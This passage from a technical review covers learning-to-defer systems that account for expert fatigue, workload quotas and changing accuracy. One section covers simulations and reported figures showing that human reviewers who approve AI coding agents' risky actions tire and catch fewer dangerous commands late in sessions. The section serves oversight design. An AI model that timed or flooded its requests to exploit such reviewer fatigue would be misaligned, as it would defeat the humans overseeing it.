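The myopic rule's only mistake is that it defers case 1 to the fresh expert, even though the AI was nearly as good on that case. The best rule is equivalent to a fixed threshold, such as deferring whenever the AI's accuracy is below 0.80. The designer needs the fatigue curve to set that threshold, but the system doesn't have to track the expert's workload during the session. Shuffling the six cases would leave the best rule's total at 5.35.

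An algorithm can rank a whole batch of overnight mammograms before the radiologist arrives. When cases arrive during the session, the designer has to forecast how many hard ones it will include, and should adjust the deferral threshold if the forecast proves wrong. Over a long session with a steady mix of cases, these adjustments are small.

The same reasoning links cumulative load to shared load. If the expert's accuracy starts at 95% and falls by 6 points for each tenth of the session's cases they handle, their average accuracy over a share d of the cases is h(d) = 0.95 − 0.3d, as in the earlier example. Their accuracy on the last deferred case is h(d) + d · h′(d). A designer who compares the AI with the expert's session average will defer 56% of cases, instead of the optimal 41% that results from using the expert's accuracy on the last deferred case.

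For this expert, a fixed threshold that defers every case on which the AI is less than 70.5% accurate reaches a total accuracy of 84.2%. In a long session with cases in random order, a myopic rule that uses the expert's exact current accuracy reaches 82.7%. It defers 90% of cases at the start, 27% at the end, and 52% overall. A well-chosen threshold that ignores fatigue during the session thus does better than a myopic rule that tracks it perfectly.

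The simulated experts of Zhang and colleagues meet the condition because their chance of error depends on the number of cases handled, not on the image. If two policies defer the same number of cases to such an expert in every session, the expert's average accuracy is the same under both, so any difference in total accuracy must come from which cases the policies leave to the AI. Such an experiment can show that a policy is good at choosing which cases to defer, but not that it is good at choosing when to defer them.

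### Why a greedy rule fails

Theorists have studied cumulative load as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose rewards are unknown at first. In *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, Heidari, Kearns and Roth model crowdworkers whose performance changes as they repeat similar tasks. The total reward depends on how many times each worker is chosen, not on the order. They prove that when every worker's performance declines with use, it is optimal to always pick the worker who currently performs best.

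That seems to support the myopic rule when tasks are interchangeable, as theirs are. In a deferral system, the AI's accuracy varies from case to case, and once an easy case has passed, the AI can no longer be used on it. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) covers this situation by combining an arm that declines with use and an arm that declines with time. In a session of 200 cases, this would correspond to an expert who is always right on the first 100 cases they handle and always wrong afterwards, and an AI that is right half the time during the first 100 cases of the session and never after that.

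A greedy rule uses the expert for the first 100 cases, after which neither the expert nor the AI is useful, so it makes 100 correct decisions. Using the AI first and then the expert gives 50 + 100 = 150. The expert makes 100 correct decisions under both plans, so the greedy rule loses only the 50 that the AI could have contributed. In general, the greedy rule can lose as many correct decisions as a quarter of the session's length, even if it knows everyone's current accuracy exactly.

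Seznec and colleagues also proved a limit on learning. During the first 100 cases, nobody can tell the expert above from one who never tires, yet the system should save the first expert for later and use the second throughout. Whatever a learning algorithm does in that period, it will lose at least an eighth of the session's length, or 25 decisions, with one of the two. These are worst cases, and real experts don't collapse from perfect accuracy to none. But the proof means that a system can't count on learning a fatigue curve during the session in which it needs it, so the curve has to come from earlier sessions or from other people.

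### What makes timing matter

The most obvious reason timing matters is that experts can recover between cases. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time when rested and 75% immediately after another case, and a pause of one case restores full accuracy. Two deferrals in a row give 1.70 correct decisions on average, while two with a pause between them give 1.90. The result depends on timing as well as the number of deferrals, so the earlier proof no longer applies. Seznec and colleagues cite bandit models with this feature, including one of recommender systems in which listeners tire of a genre and later regain interest.

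The order of cases also matters if fatigue lowers accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones. Say a fresh expert is right on 98% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and a tired expert on 96% and 60%. Reading one of each with the hard case first gives an expected 0.90 + 0.96 = 1.86 correct answers, and the reverse order gives 0.98 + 0.60 = 1.58. If fatigue lowered accuracy by 10 points on every case, hard or easy, the order would again make no difference, although the choice of cases would.

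Hard cases may also tire the expert more. This can favour leaving them until last, so that the expert is fresher for the other cases, which weighs against the previous argument.

The best deferral rule also depends on external drift, meaning changes in human accuracy that workload doesn't cause. If a radiologist is 5 percentage points less accurate after 11:00 regardless of workload, deferring a case at 10:00 improves expected accuracy by 5 points more than deferring the same case at noon.

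Timing also matters when the stakes are unequal. The proof is based on the number of correct decisions, all weighted equally. If a missed cancer matters far more than a false alarm, decisions need different weights, and the weighted total is higher when the expert reads the most important cases while still fresh. If the data show no recovery, interaction, drift or difference in stakes, a designer can ignore timing and concentrate on the threshold.

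### Warm-up reverses the sign

While the expert is still warming up, handling one more case can raise the value of the remaining session. V(n + 1) then exceeds V(n), so the marginal cost of deferral is negative, and the system should sometimes defer a case even though the AI is better on it.

Suppose an expert is right with probability 0.80 on the first case they read and 0.90 on the second, while the AI is right with probability 0.82 on the first case and 0.60 on the second. The myopic rule leaves the first case to the AI and gives the second to an expert who has not warmed up, so the expected number of correct answers is 0.82 + 0.80 = 1.62. Deferring both cases raises it to 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70. The expert is 2 percentage points less accurate than the AI on the first case, but reading it makes the expert 10 points more accurate on the second.

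A greedy rule may miss the benefit of an arm that improves with use. Heidari and colleagues give an example with one arm that always yields a reward of 0.1 and another that yields i/T on its i-th use, where T is the number of rounds. With 200 rounds, the improving arm yields only 0.005 at first, so a greedy rule stays with the constant arm and gets a total reward of 20. Using the improving arm in every round would have yielded about 100.

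The count-only result still holds with a warm-up, since the expert's total still depends only on the number of cases. The stopping rule changes, however, because the first few deferrals may lose accuracy even when a larger number would gain it. Take the expert from the earlier fatigue-curve example, who starts at 80%, peaks at 90% after 10 cases and is half-way through the decline to 60% after 60. Compare this expert with an AI that is right on 84% of all cases, in a session of 100:

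| Cases deferred | Change in expected correct decisions, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 |
| 12 | about 0 |
| 54 (the best number) | +2.2 |

In such a session, deferring only five cases to the expert is worse than deferring many more or none at all. The designer therefore has to compare every possible number of deferrals instead of stopping at the first one that doesn't help.

Choosing well is harder when the curve is unknown. Heidari and colleagues give learning algorithms for workers who only improve, at a diminishing rate, and for workers who only decline. They left open the case of workers who improve and then decline, and noted that simply combining their two algorithms doesn't solve it.

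### A simulated reviewer of AI agents' actions

AI coding agents run commands and edit files, and a common safeguard is to pause risky actions until a human reviewer approves them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when the reviewer tires. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets it run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise escalates (defers) it to the reviewer.

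Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. He classed 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The reviewer is a formula. After ℓ escalations, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

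The reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first C actions, then falls by 2 percentage points with each further action, reaching a floor of 20% after 40 more. Any dangerous action that the guard doesn't escalate goes ahead.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
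| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, safety peaks below full escalation. Turan had also run a separate analysis without fatigue, which weighted letting a forbidden action run 50 times as heavily as a false alarm and favoured escalating almost everything.

The best escalation rates are well above the reviewer's capacity. A 64% rate sends the reviewer 80 of 125 actions, though the reviewer begins to tire after 10 or 25. High rates work best because even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five of the dangerous actions they see, while those the guard lets through are never caught. Extra escalations do harm by tiring the reviewer before later dangerous actions arrive.

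The order of the actions therefore matters in this simulation, even though the reviewer's reliability depends only on a count. Turan's measure counts only dangerous actions, an extreme case of unequal stakes. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, then by the formula, roughly 61%, 51% and 35% of them would get through under full escalation. The simulated figures are higher, presumably because the dangerous actions tended to come late in his list. If the guard could collect all the actions and show the riskiest first, escalating more would never reduce safety in this model, because each added action would go to the end, where it would still have a 20% chance of being caught without affecting earlier reviews. However, an agent that needs permission to continue usually can't wait for all the actions to be collected and ranked.

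Turan says that the peak results from the assumed reviewer and is not a finding about people. He did not fit the decline to human data, and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The labels are also open to dispute, because three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on the 125 actions (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The simulation shows that more human review can reduce safety under plausible assumptions, but a real team can't rely on its escalation rates.

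Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more informative test, which used commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the company blog Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

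The decline is in the same direction as in Turan's model, but his reviewer starts at a very different level, 100%. As with the CIFAR-10H annotators, the decline could also be due to time spent working. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. By the standard comparison, the classifier does better than people at every level of load, which justifies fewer prompts even without fatigue, unless people catch the commands that the classifier misses.

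## Limiting each expert's workload

A designer who has no fatigue curve can still limit how many cases each expert receives. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) cite a radiologist's misdiagnosis, which they attribute to his reading 162 cases that day, compared with an average of 50. Even a crude limit would have prevented that workload. Teams of experts also need limits because the standard rule sends each case to whoever is most likely to be right, so an expert who is best on every case receives all of them.

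### Quotas at assignment time

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a fraud-detection system with built-in quotas. DeCCaF trains two models and then solves an assignment problem.

One model, a classifier, estimates the probability of fraud. The other, the human expertise model, estimates the probability that a given expert will decide a given case correctly. DeCCaF needs only one expert's answer per training case, which is what ordinary records usually contain, whereas most earlier methods needed every expert's answer on every case. Each reviewed case provides evidence about the analyst who reviewed it and, because one model covers the whole team, about habits the analysts share. Alves and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the two models reproduce the standard rule for several experts.

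The models were deliberately trained separately, because joint training allows the classifier to perform poorly on cases it is likely to defer. The classifier still has to decide some of those cases when an expert is absent or has reached a quota.

A missed fraud has a cost of 1, and a wrongly rejected application has a cost of λ. In the main setting λ is 0.057, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17 wrongly rejected applications. During training, DeCCaF multiplies the loss on each case by the cost of getting that case wrong. As a result, for any single case, the option with the highest probability under the trained model also has the lowest expected cost.

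The quotas enter last. For a batch of cases, such as one day's alerts, let p(i, j) be the estimated probability that decision-maker j (an expert or the AI) is right on case i. Let A(i, j) be 1 if j receives case i and 0 otherwise, and let H(j) be expert j's quota. The system then chooses A to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) · A(i, j)

subject to Σᵢ A(i, j) = H(j) for each expert j, and Σⱼ A(i, j) = 1 for each case i

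The first condition requires each quota to be filled exactly, but a designer can make the quota a maximum by replacing "=" with "≤". The second condition assigns each case to one decision-maker.

Assigning a whole batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two experts can take one case each. On the first case they would be right with probability 0.95 and 0.90, and on the second with 0.94 and 0.60. A greedy system gives the first case to the first expert, who is more likely to get it right, and leaves the second case to the second expert. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 0.90 + 0.94 = 1.84. Alves and colleagues used a general constraint solver with a time limit, but ordinary linear programming also solves the problem exactly, because the constraints only concern how many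 cases each expert gets.

Once quotas bind, the solver compares gains on different cases, so the cost weighting needs a correction. A gain of ten percentage points saves about five times as much expected cost on an application with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 5% chance, yet both gains count equally in the sum. Multiplying each case's probabilities by f + λ(1 − f), where f is the case's unweighted chance of fraud, fixes this.

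Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided the alerts among the classifier and nine simulated analysts, with about a tenth for each. The main competitor, one-vs-all, trains a separate model for each expert and moves to the next-best expert when a quota is full. At the main cost ratio, the costs per 100 alerts were:

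| Who decides | Stricter alert threshold | Looser alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reject every flagged application) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment within quotas | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-vs-all | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF was tested in six scenarios that combined two alert thresholds with three cost ratios. It significantly beat one-vs-all in five of them, and Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In the sixth, which had the stricter threshold and the lowest cost for false alarms, it did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the expertise model's predictions did not separate an analyst's right decisions from wrong ones. DeCCaF still beat one-vs-all at the same cost ratio with the looser threshold, perhaps because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

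### What FiFAR supplies

Few public datasets record several experts' decisions on the same cases, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023) generated decisions by 50 synthetic fraud analysts for the same kind of bank-account application. The chance that an analyst rejects a legitimate application is σ(β₀ − α · s(x)), and the chance of accepting a fraudulent one is σ(β₁ + α · s(x)). Here σ turns any number into a probability, s(x) is a weighted and scaled sum of the application's features and the AI's score, β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how much errors vary from case to case. Some analysts rely heavily on the AI's score, some use few features, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

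FiFAR also supplies quotas for 300 test scenarios, which vary the batch size, the share of cases that people review, the number of absent analysts and how evenly the work is divided. But the error formulas contain no term for load, so an analyst's 500th decision is as reliable as the first. The DeCCaF experiment uses the same formulas for its analysts. Both can therefore test how well a system assigns cases when quotas exist for other reasons, but not whether a quota protects accuracy. To study load, a designer could let β₀ and β₁ rise with the number of cases an analyst has handled.

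Modelling the analysts didn't always help. With a mixed team in a typical scenario, a simple rule that sent high-scoring alerts to analysts at random had a loss of 753, compared with 780 for each of two methods that predicted each analyst's errors and 918 for the AI alone. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few frauds for good predictions. When every analyst relied on the AI's score, which made them easier to predict, assigning the whole batch by linear programming had a loss of 783 in one scenario, compared with 815 for random assignment and 900 for greedy assignment. They also warn that synthetic experts cannot replace real ones when training a system for use. Feedzai (2025), the fraud-prevention company where they did this work, has openly released FiFAR along with OpenL2D, a tool for generating synthetic experts.

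### Limits during training

Nguyen and colleagues build the limit into training. In their model, a gating network (a rejector that chooses among several experts and the AI) picks a decision-maker z for each case, and that decision-maker's answer should match the true label y. The records lack two things: who ought to have decided each case, and what the experts who never saw it would have answered. Nguyen and colleagues treat both as hidden variables and look for the model parameters that maximise

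Σᵢ log P(yᵢ, recorded answers on case i | xᵢ)

They do this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current models to estimate the missing answers and the probability qᵢ(z) that z is the right decision-maker for case i. The M-step refits the models to those estimates.

The limit enters between the steps. The algorithm replaces each qᵢ with the closest distribution q̃ᵢ that keeps every decision-maker's average share within bounds:

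minimise KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ) subject to ε_low ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ q̃ᵢ(z) ≤ ε_high for each z

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In the solution, q̃ᵢ(z) is proportional to qᵢ(z) · exp(−c_z), where c_z is a penalty for using z. The penalty is positive for an expert who would otherwise exceed the upper bound. Because it is the same on every case, the expert mainly loses cases that somebody else could have decided nearly as well.

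Nguyen and colleagues compared giving experts equal shares of the work with leaving their shares unrestricted. They used Chaoyang, a set of tissue images labeled by three pathologists who are right on about 91%, 87% and 99% of images. When the AI classified about a quarter of the images itself, the unrestricted system sent 46% of all images to the best pathologist and reached 97.42% accuracy. Equal shares cut that pathologist's load to 26% and accuracy to 96.35%. Without the best pathologist, and with the AI classifying about half the images, accuracy was 90.13% with unrestricted shares and 89.69% with equal shares.

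The labels had already been recorded, so giving an expert more images could not tire them. In the three-pathologist test, the unrestricted system would lose its advantage if the heavier workload made the best pathologist about 2.3 percentage points less accurate and left the others unaffected. On MiceBone, an image dataset with eight annotators, dividing the work equally gave better results even without fatigue. The unrestricted system favoured the annotator who had scored best on the training images, but that annotator did less well on new ones.

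The treatment of missing labels also improved results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. With two simulated experts and 70% of their labels missing, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 71.19 out of 100, compared with 67.68 for a simpler method that skips experts with missing labels and 75.38 with complete labels.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, limit the experts' combined share instead. Their system, CL2DC, can use the AI alone, any expert alone, or the AI together with any expert, in which case another network merges the two answers. If g_o(x) is the probability of choosing option o and ℓ_o(x) the loss from that option, training aims to

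minimise (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_o g_o(xᵢ) · ℓ_o(xᵢ) subject to (1/N) Σᵢ g_AI(xᵢ) ≥ ε

where ε is the target coverage. Without the constraint, the system would hardly ever use the AI alone, because the experts are usually more accurate. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues enforce it with a penalty, β · max(0, ε − average g_AI)², and increase β as training goes on. A fixed weight is hard to tune. When Nguyen, Do and Carneiro tried a similar penalty with a coverage target of 20%, a weight of 1 produced 0% coverage and a weight of 50 produced 100%.

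In a preprint of the same paper, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report that CL2DC's area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 88.88 on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, against 81.17 for the next-best method. On Chaoyang with all three pathologists, the scores were 88.91 and 87.93. The competing methods used the same coverage constraint. The constraint doesn't control how the human cases are divided among the experts, and on Chaoyang CL2DC favoured the most accurate pathologist. A clinic that sets ε to 0.6 limits human involvement to about 40% of images, but one person could receive all of those images.

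A system can rank the cases and defer the highest-ranked ones up to a cap, without imposing a limit during training. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues object that the system must then have all the cases before it can decide any of them. This is an obstacle when cases arrive in a live stream, but not when they are processed in an overnight batch.

Limits set during training have two weaknesses for controlling workload. They fix each expert's share of cases rather than the number, so an expert with a 25% share receives 25 cases on a day with 100 and 50 on a day with 200. They also hold only on average over the training data. In the two-pathologist test above, equal shares should have given each pathologist about 25% of the images, but one received 24.9% and the other 20.4%. DeCCaF's quotas are exact counts, and a manager can change them every morning without retraining.

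### When a limit is good enough

All three methods use the same estimate of an expert's accuracy for the first and last cases in the quota. Whether this does harm depends on the fatigue curve.

Take a session of 100 cases with the AI from the earlier example, whose accuracy rises evenly from 50% to 100%. One expert is right on 92% of the first 60 cases they handle and on 60% after that. The other is the earlier expert who starts at 95% and loses 0.6 percentage points with each case. On some days the cases are easier or harder for the AI, which moves its accuracy up or down by 10 points. The best number of deferrals, again with invented figures, is:

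| Day | Expert with a sharp drop | Expert with a steady decline |
|---|---|---|
| Easier for the AI | 60 | 32 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 41 |
| Harder for the AI | 60 | 50 |

For the first expert, a limit of 60 cases is right on all three days, and a more complex rule would not improve on it. The steep version of the two-phase fatigue curve is close to this pattern, with accuracy of 86% after 50 cases and 64% after 70.

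For the second expert, the best number of cases to assign depends on how hard the cases are. A fixed limit of 41 is still tolerable, losing only about half a correct decision per 100 on easier or harder days. A limit taken from a staffing plan can lose many more. If the quota is 80, a solver that assumes the expert is 95% accurate at every workload will fill it, because the AI is less than 95% accurate on about 90 of the cases. On an ordinary day, the session then yields about 76 correct decisions instead of 84, barely more than the 75 the AI gets alone.

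A daily quota also does not prevent bursts. Suppose a radiologist can read 12 exams an hour and has a quota of 48 a day, and 36 of those exams arrive between 9:00 and 11:00. By 11:00 the radiologist has read at most 24, so at least 12 are waiting. The system has stayed within the quota, but if the radiologist's error rate depends on recent utilization or queue length, it has already risen.

Alves and colleagues note that work balanced over a month may not be balanced each day. Similarly, work balanced over a day may not be balanced each hour. An hourly quota of eight would keep this radiologist busy for at most two-thirds of the time, but it would also give the solver fewer cases to choose from at once. In the FiFAR tests, where experts do not tire, cutting the batch from 5,000 applications to 250 raised the loss under linear programming by about 2% at most.

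### Dividing cases between two experts

Suppose 100 cases need a human decision and two experts are available. The first expert's accuracy starts at 95% and falls by 0.6 percentage points with each case. The second is right 80% of the time, however many cases they handle.

| Cases for the strong expert | Cases for the steady expert | Strong expert's average accuracy | Strong expert's accuracy on the last case | Expected correct |
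|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 65.3% | 35.6% | 65.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 71.3% | 47.6% | 73.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 80.3% | 65.6% | 80.2 |
| 25 | 75 | 87.8% | 80.6% | 82.0 |
| 0 | 100 | n/a | n/a | 80.0 |

Equal shares are barely better than leaving the strong expert out, because the steady expert would have decided each of the strong expert's last 24 cases more reliably. A manager who compares average accuracy would miss this, since the averages are 80.3% and 80%. The best division gives the strong expert cases until their accuracy on the next one would equal the steady expert's. This is the optimality condition for a single expert, with a colleague in place of the AI.

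Equal shares can also give the strong expert too few cases. If that expert's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points per case, the best plan would be to assign them all 100 cases, for about 90 correct decisions compared with 86 under equal shares. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend equal shares in practice, partly because a more accurate radiologist on a fixed salary would otherwise do more work for the same pay. This fairness concern doesn't depend on the shape of the fatigue curves.

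DeCCaF's assignment problem can use the measured curves with a small change. The designer divides each expert's quota into blocks of, say, five cases and enters each block as a separate expert, with lower accuracy for later blocks. The solver then fills the early blocks first, and in this example it would stop assigning cases to the strong expert after the fifth block, at 25 cases. This doesn't work for an expert whose accuracy is still rising as they warm up, because the solver would fill the more accurate later blocks and leave the first one empty.

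## Following an expert whose accuracy changes over a session

A quota limits how many cases an expert receives, but it does not account for changes in the expert's accuracy during a session. Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), a method by Mou and colleagues, updates its estimate of that accuracy during the session, so the system can defer less after a drop and more after a recovery.

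### A rejector that depends on time

Number the cases in a session t = 1, …, T, and let m_t be the answer the expert would give at step t. The loss adds up the standard deferral loss over the session:

L(h, r) = Σ_t E[ (1 − r(x, t)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x, t) · 1{m_t ≠ y} ]

The classifier h(x) does not depend on t, because a tumour looks the same at 9:00 and at noon. Only the rejector r(x, t) does. Earlier deferrals have no effect on the expert's accuracy in this model, so minimising each term separately still minimises the sum. The best rejector defers exactly when

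P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

where P_t is the probability at step t. Compared with the standard rule, only the subscript is new, and it matters only when the expert's accuracy crosses the AI's. Suppose the AI has an 88% chance of being right on an image. An expert who slips from 95% to 90% should still receive it, but one who slips to 85% should not. If the expert stays better than the AI all session, or stays worse, knowing the time gains nothing.

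Mou and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one has a separate "defer" output, or head, for each time step, and all the heads share one classifier. The loss at step t is Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, with that step's head in place of the single "defer" output. This loss is still consistent, meaning that at its minimum, picking the output with the largest share reproduces the time-dependent rule. However, each head has less training data. In the image experiment below, each head learns from the 900 training images at its own step, while a single head would learn from all 45,000.

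The other version uses a recurrent neural network, which processes the cases in order and carries forward a summary z_t of the session so far:

z_t = ψ(z_{t−1}, f_t, c_{t−1})

Here ψ is the trained network, f_t describes the current case, and c_{t−1} is 1 if the expert was right on the previous case and 0 otherwise. The deferral score is computed from z_t. The consistency proof for this version assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities and that, once the current case is known, the history gives no further information about its true label. A run of patients from the same road accident could violate the second assumption.

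### Feedback in training and in use

The training data contain an expert's answer to every case, so c is the expert's true correctness at every step. After deployment, the system can check whether the expert was right only on the cases it deferred. For the other cases, the network receives the last observed value, or a fixed starting value if the system has not deferred any cases yet.

Suppose a radiologist gets the 12th case right and the AI decides the next eight. The network then receives "right" nine times in a row, although the radiologist answered only one of those cases. In training, the same input meant nine correct answers. A designer could reduce this mismatch by also hiding the outcomes of undeferred cases during training, and by adding an input for how old the last outcome is. Mou and colleagues trained with full feedback but tested the recurrent version on CIFAR-10 with feedback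 on deferred cases only, so those results include any harm from the mismatch.

### Three annotators from CIFAR-10H

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Mou and colleagues used three of the 18 annotators whose accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of 200 images, then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had the brief collapse and recovery described earlier. Annotator 54 declined in the second half and partly recovered.

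The researchers smoothed each person's record into an accuracy curve of 50 steps. At each step, the simulated expert was right with the probability given by the curve, regardless of the image. The baseline was a standard system trained on the same sequences without information about time. The researchers tested each trained model on 20,000 simulated sessions, and the figures below are averages over five training runs.

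| System accuracy | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| One head per step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent version | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent version without feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

The recurrent version's largest gain, 3.3 points, is with annotator 454, who passed only six of ten attention checks and may have stopped trying rather than grown tired. The gains are about 2 points and 1 point for the two annotators who passed the checks.

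Unlike the simulated experts, real people find some images harder than others. Mou and colleagues therefore also replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had given. The recurrent version beat the standard system by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 points for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 points for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). The last gain could be due to chance.

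The gains in the replay persist when images differ in difficulty, but the replay doesn't show whether they would persist in a new session. The accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers, so the system in effect used advance information that annotator 454's accuracy would drop after about 120 images. In practice, the curve has to come from earlier sessions, and one session per person isn't enough to tell whether the drop would come at the same point the next day.

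### Chest X-rays and tweets

The second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. The pattern of drift came from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the version that senior staff had reviewed. The reports matched less closely as each working day went on, with a partial recovery around midday.

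Because similarity between reports does not measure accuracy, Mou and colleagues kept the shape of the curve but rescaled it to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range of balanced accuracies of individual CheXpert radiologists. This 19-point range was still too small to change the deferral decisions. They then doubled the differences between weekdays, multiplied the fluctuations within each day by six, and capped the result so that the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 100%.

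With this amplified drift, the recurrent version raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, and the version with one head per step reached 0.837. (AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it.) With a second curve, from the emergency department, the recurrent version raised AUROC from 0.774 to 0.806. Mou and colleagues call the amplified curves a stress test. Designers may find it more useful that time mattered on these X-rays only when the drift was this large.

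In the third experiment, the system sorted tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. Sequences were only ten tweets long, and the three accuracy curves were invented:

| Simulated expert | Standard system | One head per step | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 100% to 55% | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| Warms up, then tires | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
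| Improves with practice from 65% to about 94% | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |

The classifier alone was right on about 88% of tweets. Mou and colleagues designed every accuracy curve to cross that level, which gives a time-aware rejector something to gain. The second curve uses the two-phase formula of Zhang and colleagues but replaces workload with position in the sequence. The simulated moderator therefore tires as the sequence goes on, even if the AI decides every tweet.

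### When feedback matters

Removing the feedback from the recurrent version lowers performance on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.36 points. The simulated expert's accuracy follows the same curve in training and testing, so the system can predict it mostly from the position in the session. For example, the network can learn that annotator 454 is unreliable at step 40 without observing any mistakes. The 0.36-point drop, measured for that annotator, is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21 over the five training runs.

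Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the learned pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, at ten different places in the session, without retraining. During these dips, feedback added 0.58 points for annotator 454, 0.39 for annotator 1004 and 0.20 for annotator 54. These gains only partly offset the effect of the dips. For annotator 1004, the recurrent version's lead over the standard system still shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74.

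Delaying feedback did more harm than adding errors to it. When the network received outcomes only every ten steps, their value for annotator 454 fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points. Flipping 30% of the outcomes at random reduced it only to 0.27. A colleague's quick but fallible opinion may therefore be more useful for tracking an expert's accuracy than a biopsy result that arrives weeks later.

The two versions also perform differently when a session runs longer than those in training. Mou and colleagues extended the sessions from the 50 steps used in training to 60. The version with one head per step reused its last head for the extra steps and beat the standard system in every test. The recurrent version did worse than the standard system in some tests. The largest gap was 1.6 points, when annotator 54's accuracy fell by a further 10 points after step 50.

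### Learning while experts change

EDA-L2D needs past sessions in which the expert answered every case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns during use instead. In each round, the system receives a case and a list of available experts, then either predicts a label itself or picks an expert. The only feedback is whether that choice was correct. Both the pool of experts and each expert's reliability can change from round to round.

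With probability 1 − γ_t, the system takes the action with the highest score. Otherwise it picks at random among all the labels and available experts. These random picks are *exploration*: without them, an expert with a low score would never get the chance to raise it. When the system updates its scores, it divides what it observed by the probability of the action it took, so that rarely tried actions count for more and the estimates are right on average. The exploration rate is

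γ_t = min(1/2, t^(−1/3))

which is 10% at round 1,000 and about 2% at round 100,000.

Dang and colleagues compared the system with the best fixed rule in hindsight. They proved, under conditions on the model, that the system's expected extra loss over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. A fixed rule can use the time of day if the designer supplies it as an input, but it cannot react to a slump that its inputs don't predict, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will follow every change in an expert's accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the experts' behaviour is determined before the system makes its random choices, so it doesn't cover errors caused by workload.

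In one test, Dang and colleagues used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. These specialities gradually shifted, and the experts' availability varied at random. Overall accuracy rose as the specialities shifted, and the experts the system chose were usually right.

Another test used human labels from CIFAR-10H with added errors and experts whose accuracy did not change. The system was right on 65.2% of images, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. But the system deferred about 95% of the images, while the baseline deferred 55%. If the extra work had tired the annotators, their errors could easily have erased the 3.7-point gain.

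Random picks are also a problem where mistakes are serious. With four labels and three experts, four in seven random picks assign a label instead of deferring to an expert, which in a clinic would mean issuing a random diagnosis. A designer would want to explore only by deferring, but the theorem doesn't cover that variant.

### If deferral causes the decline

Always choosing the option that is currently most accurate is optimal under external drift, meaning changes in accuracy that the choices themselves don't cause, provided the system knows the current accuracies. Seznec and colleagues note that this holds whether accuracy falls, rises or does both. If deferral causes the decline, the same rule is myopic because it leaves out the harm to later cases.

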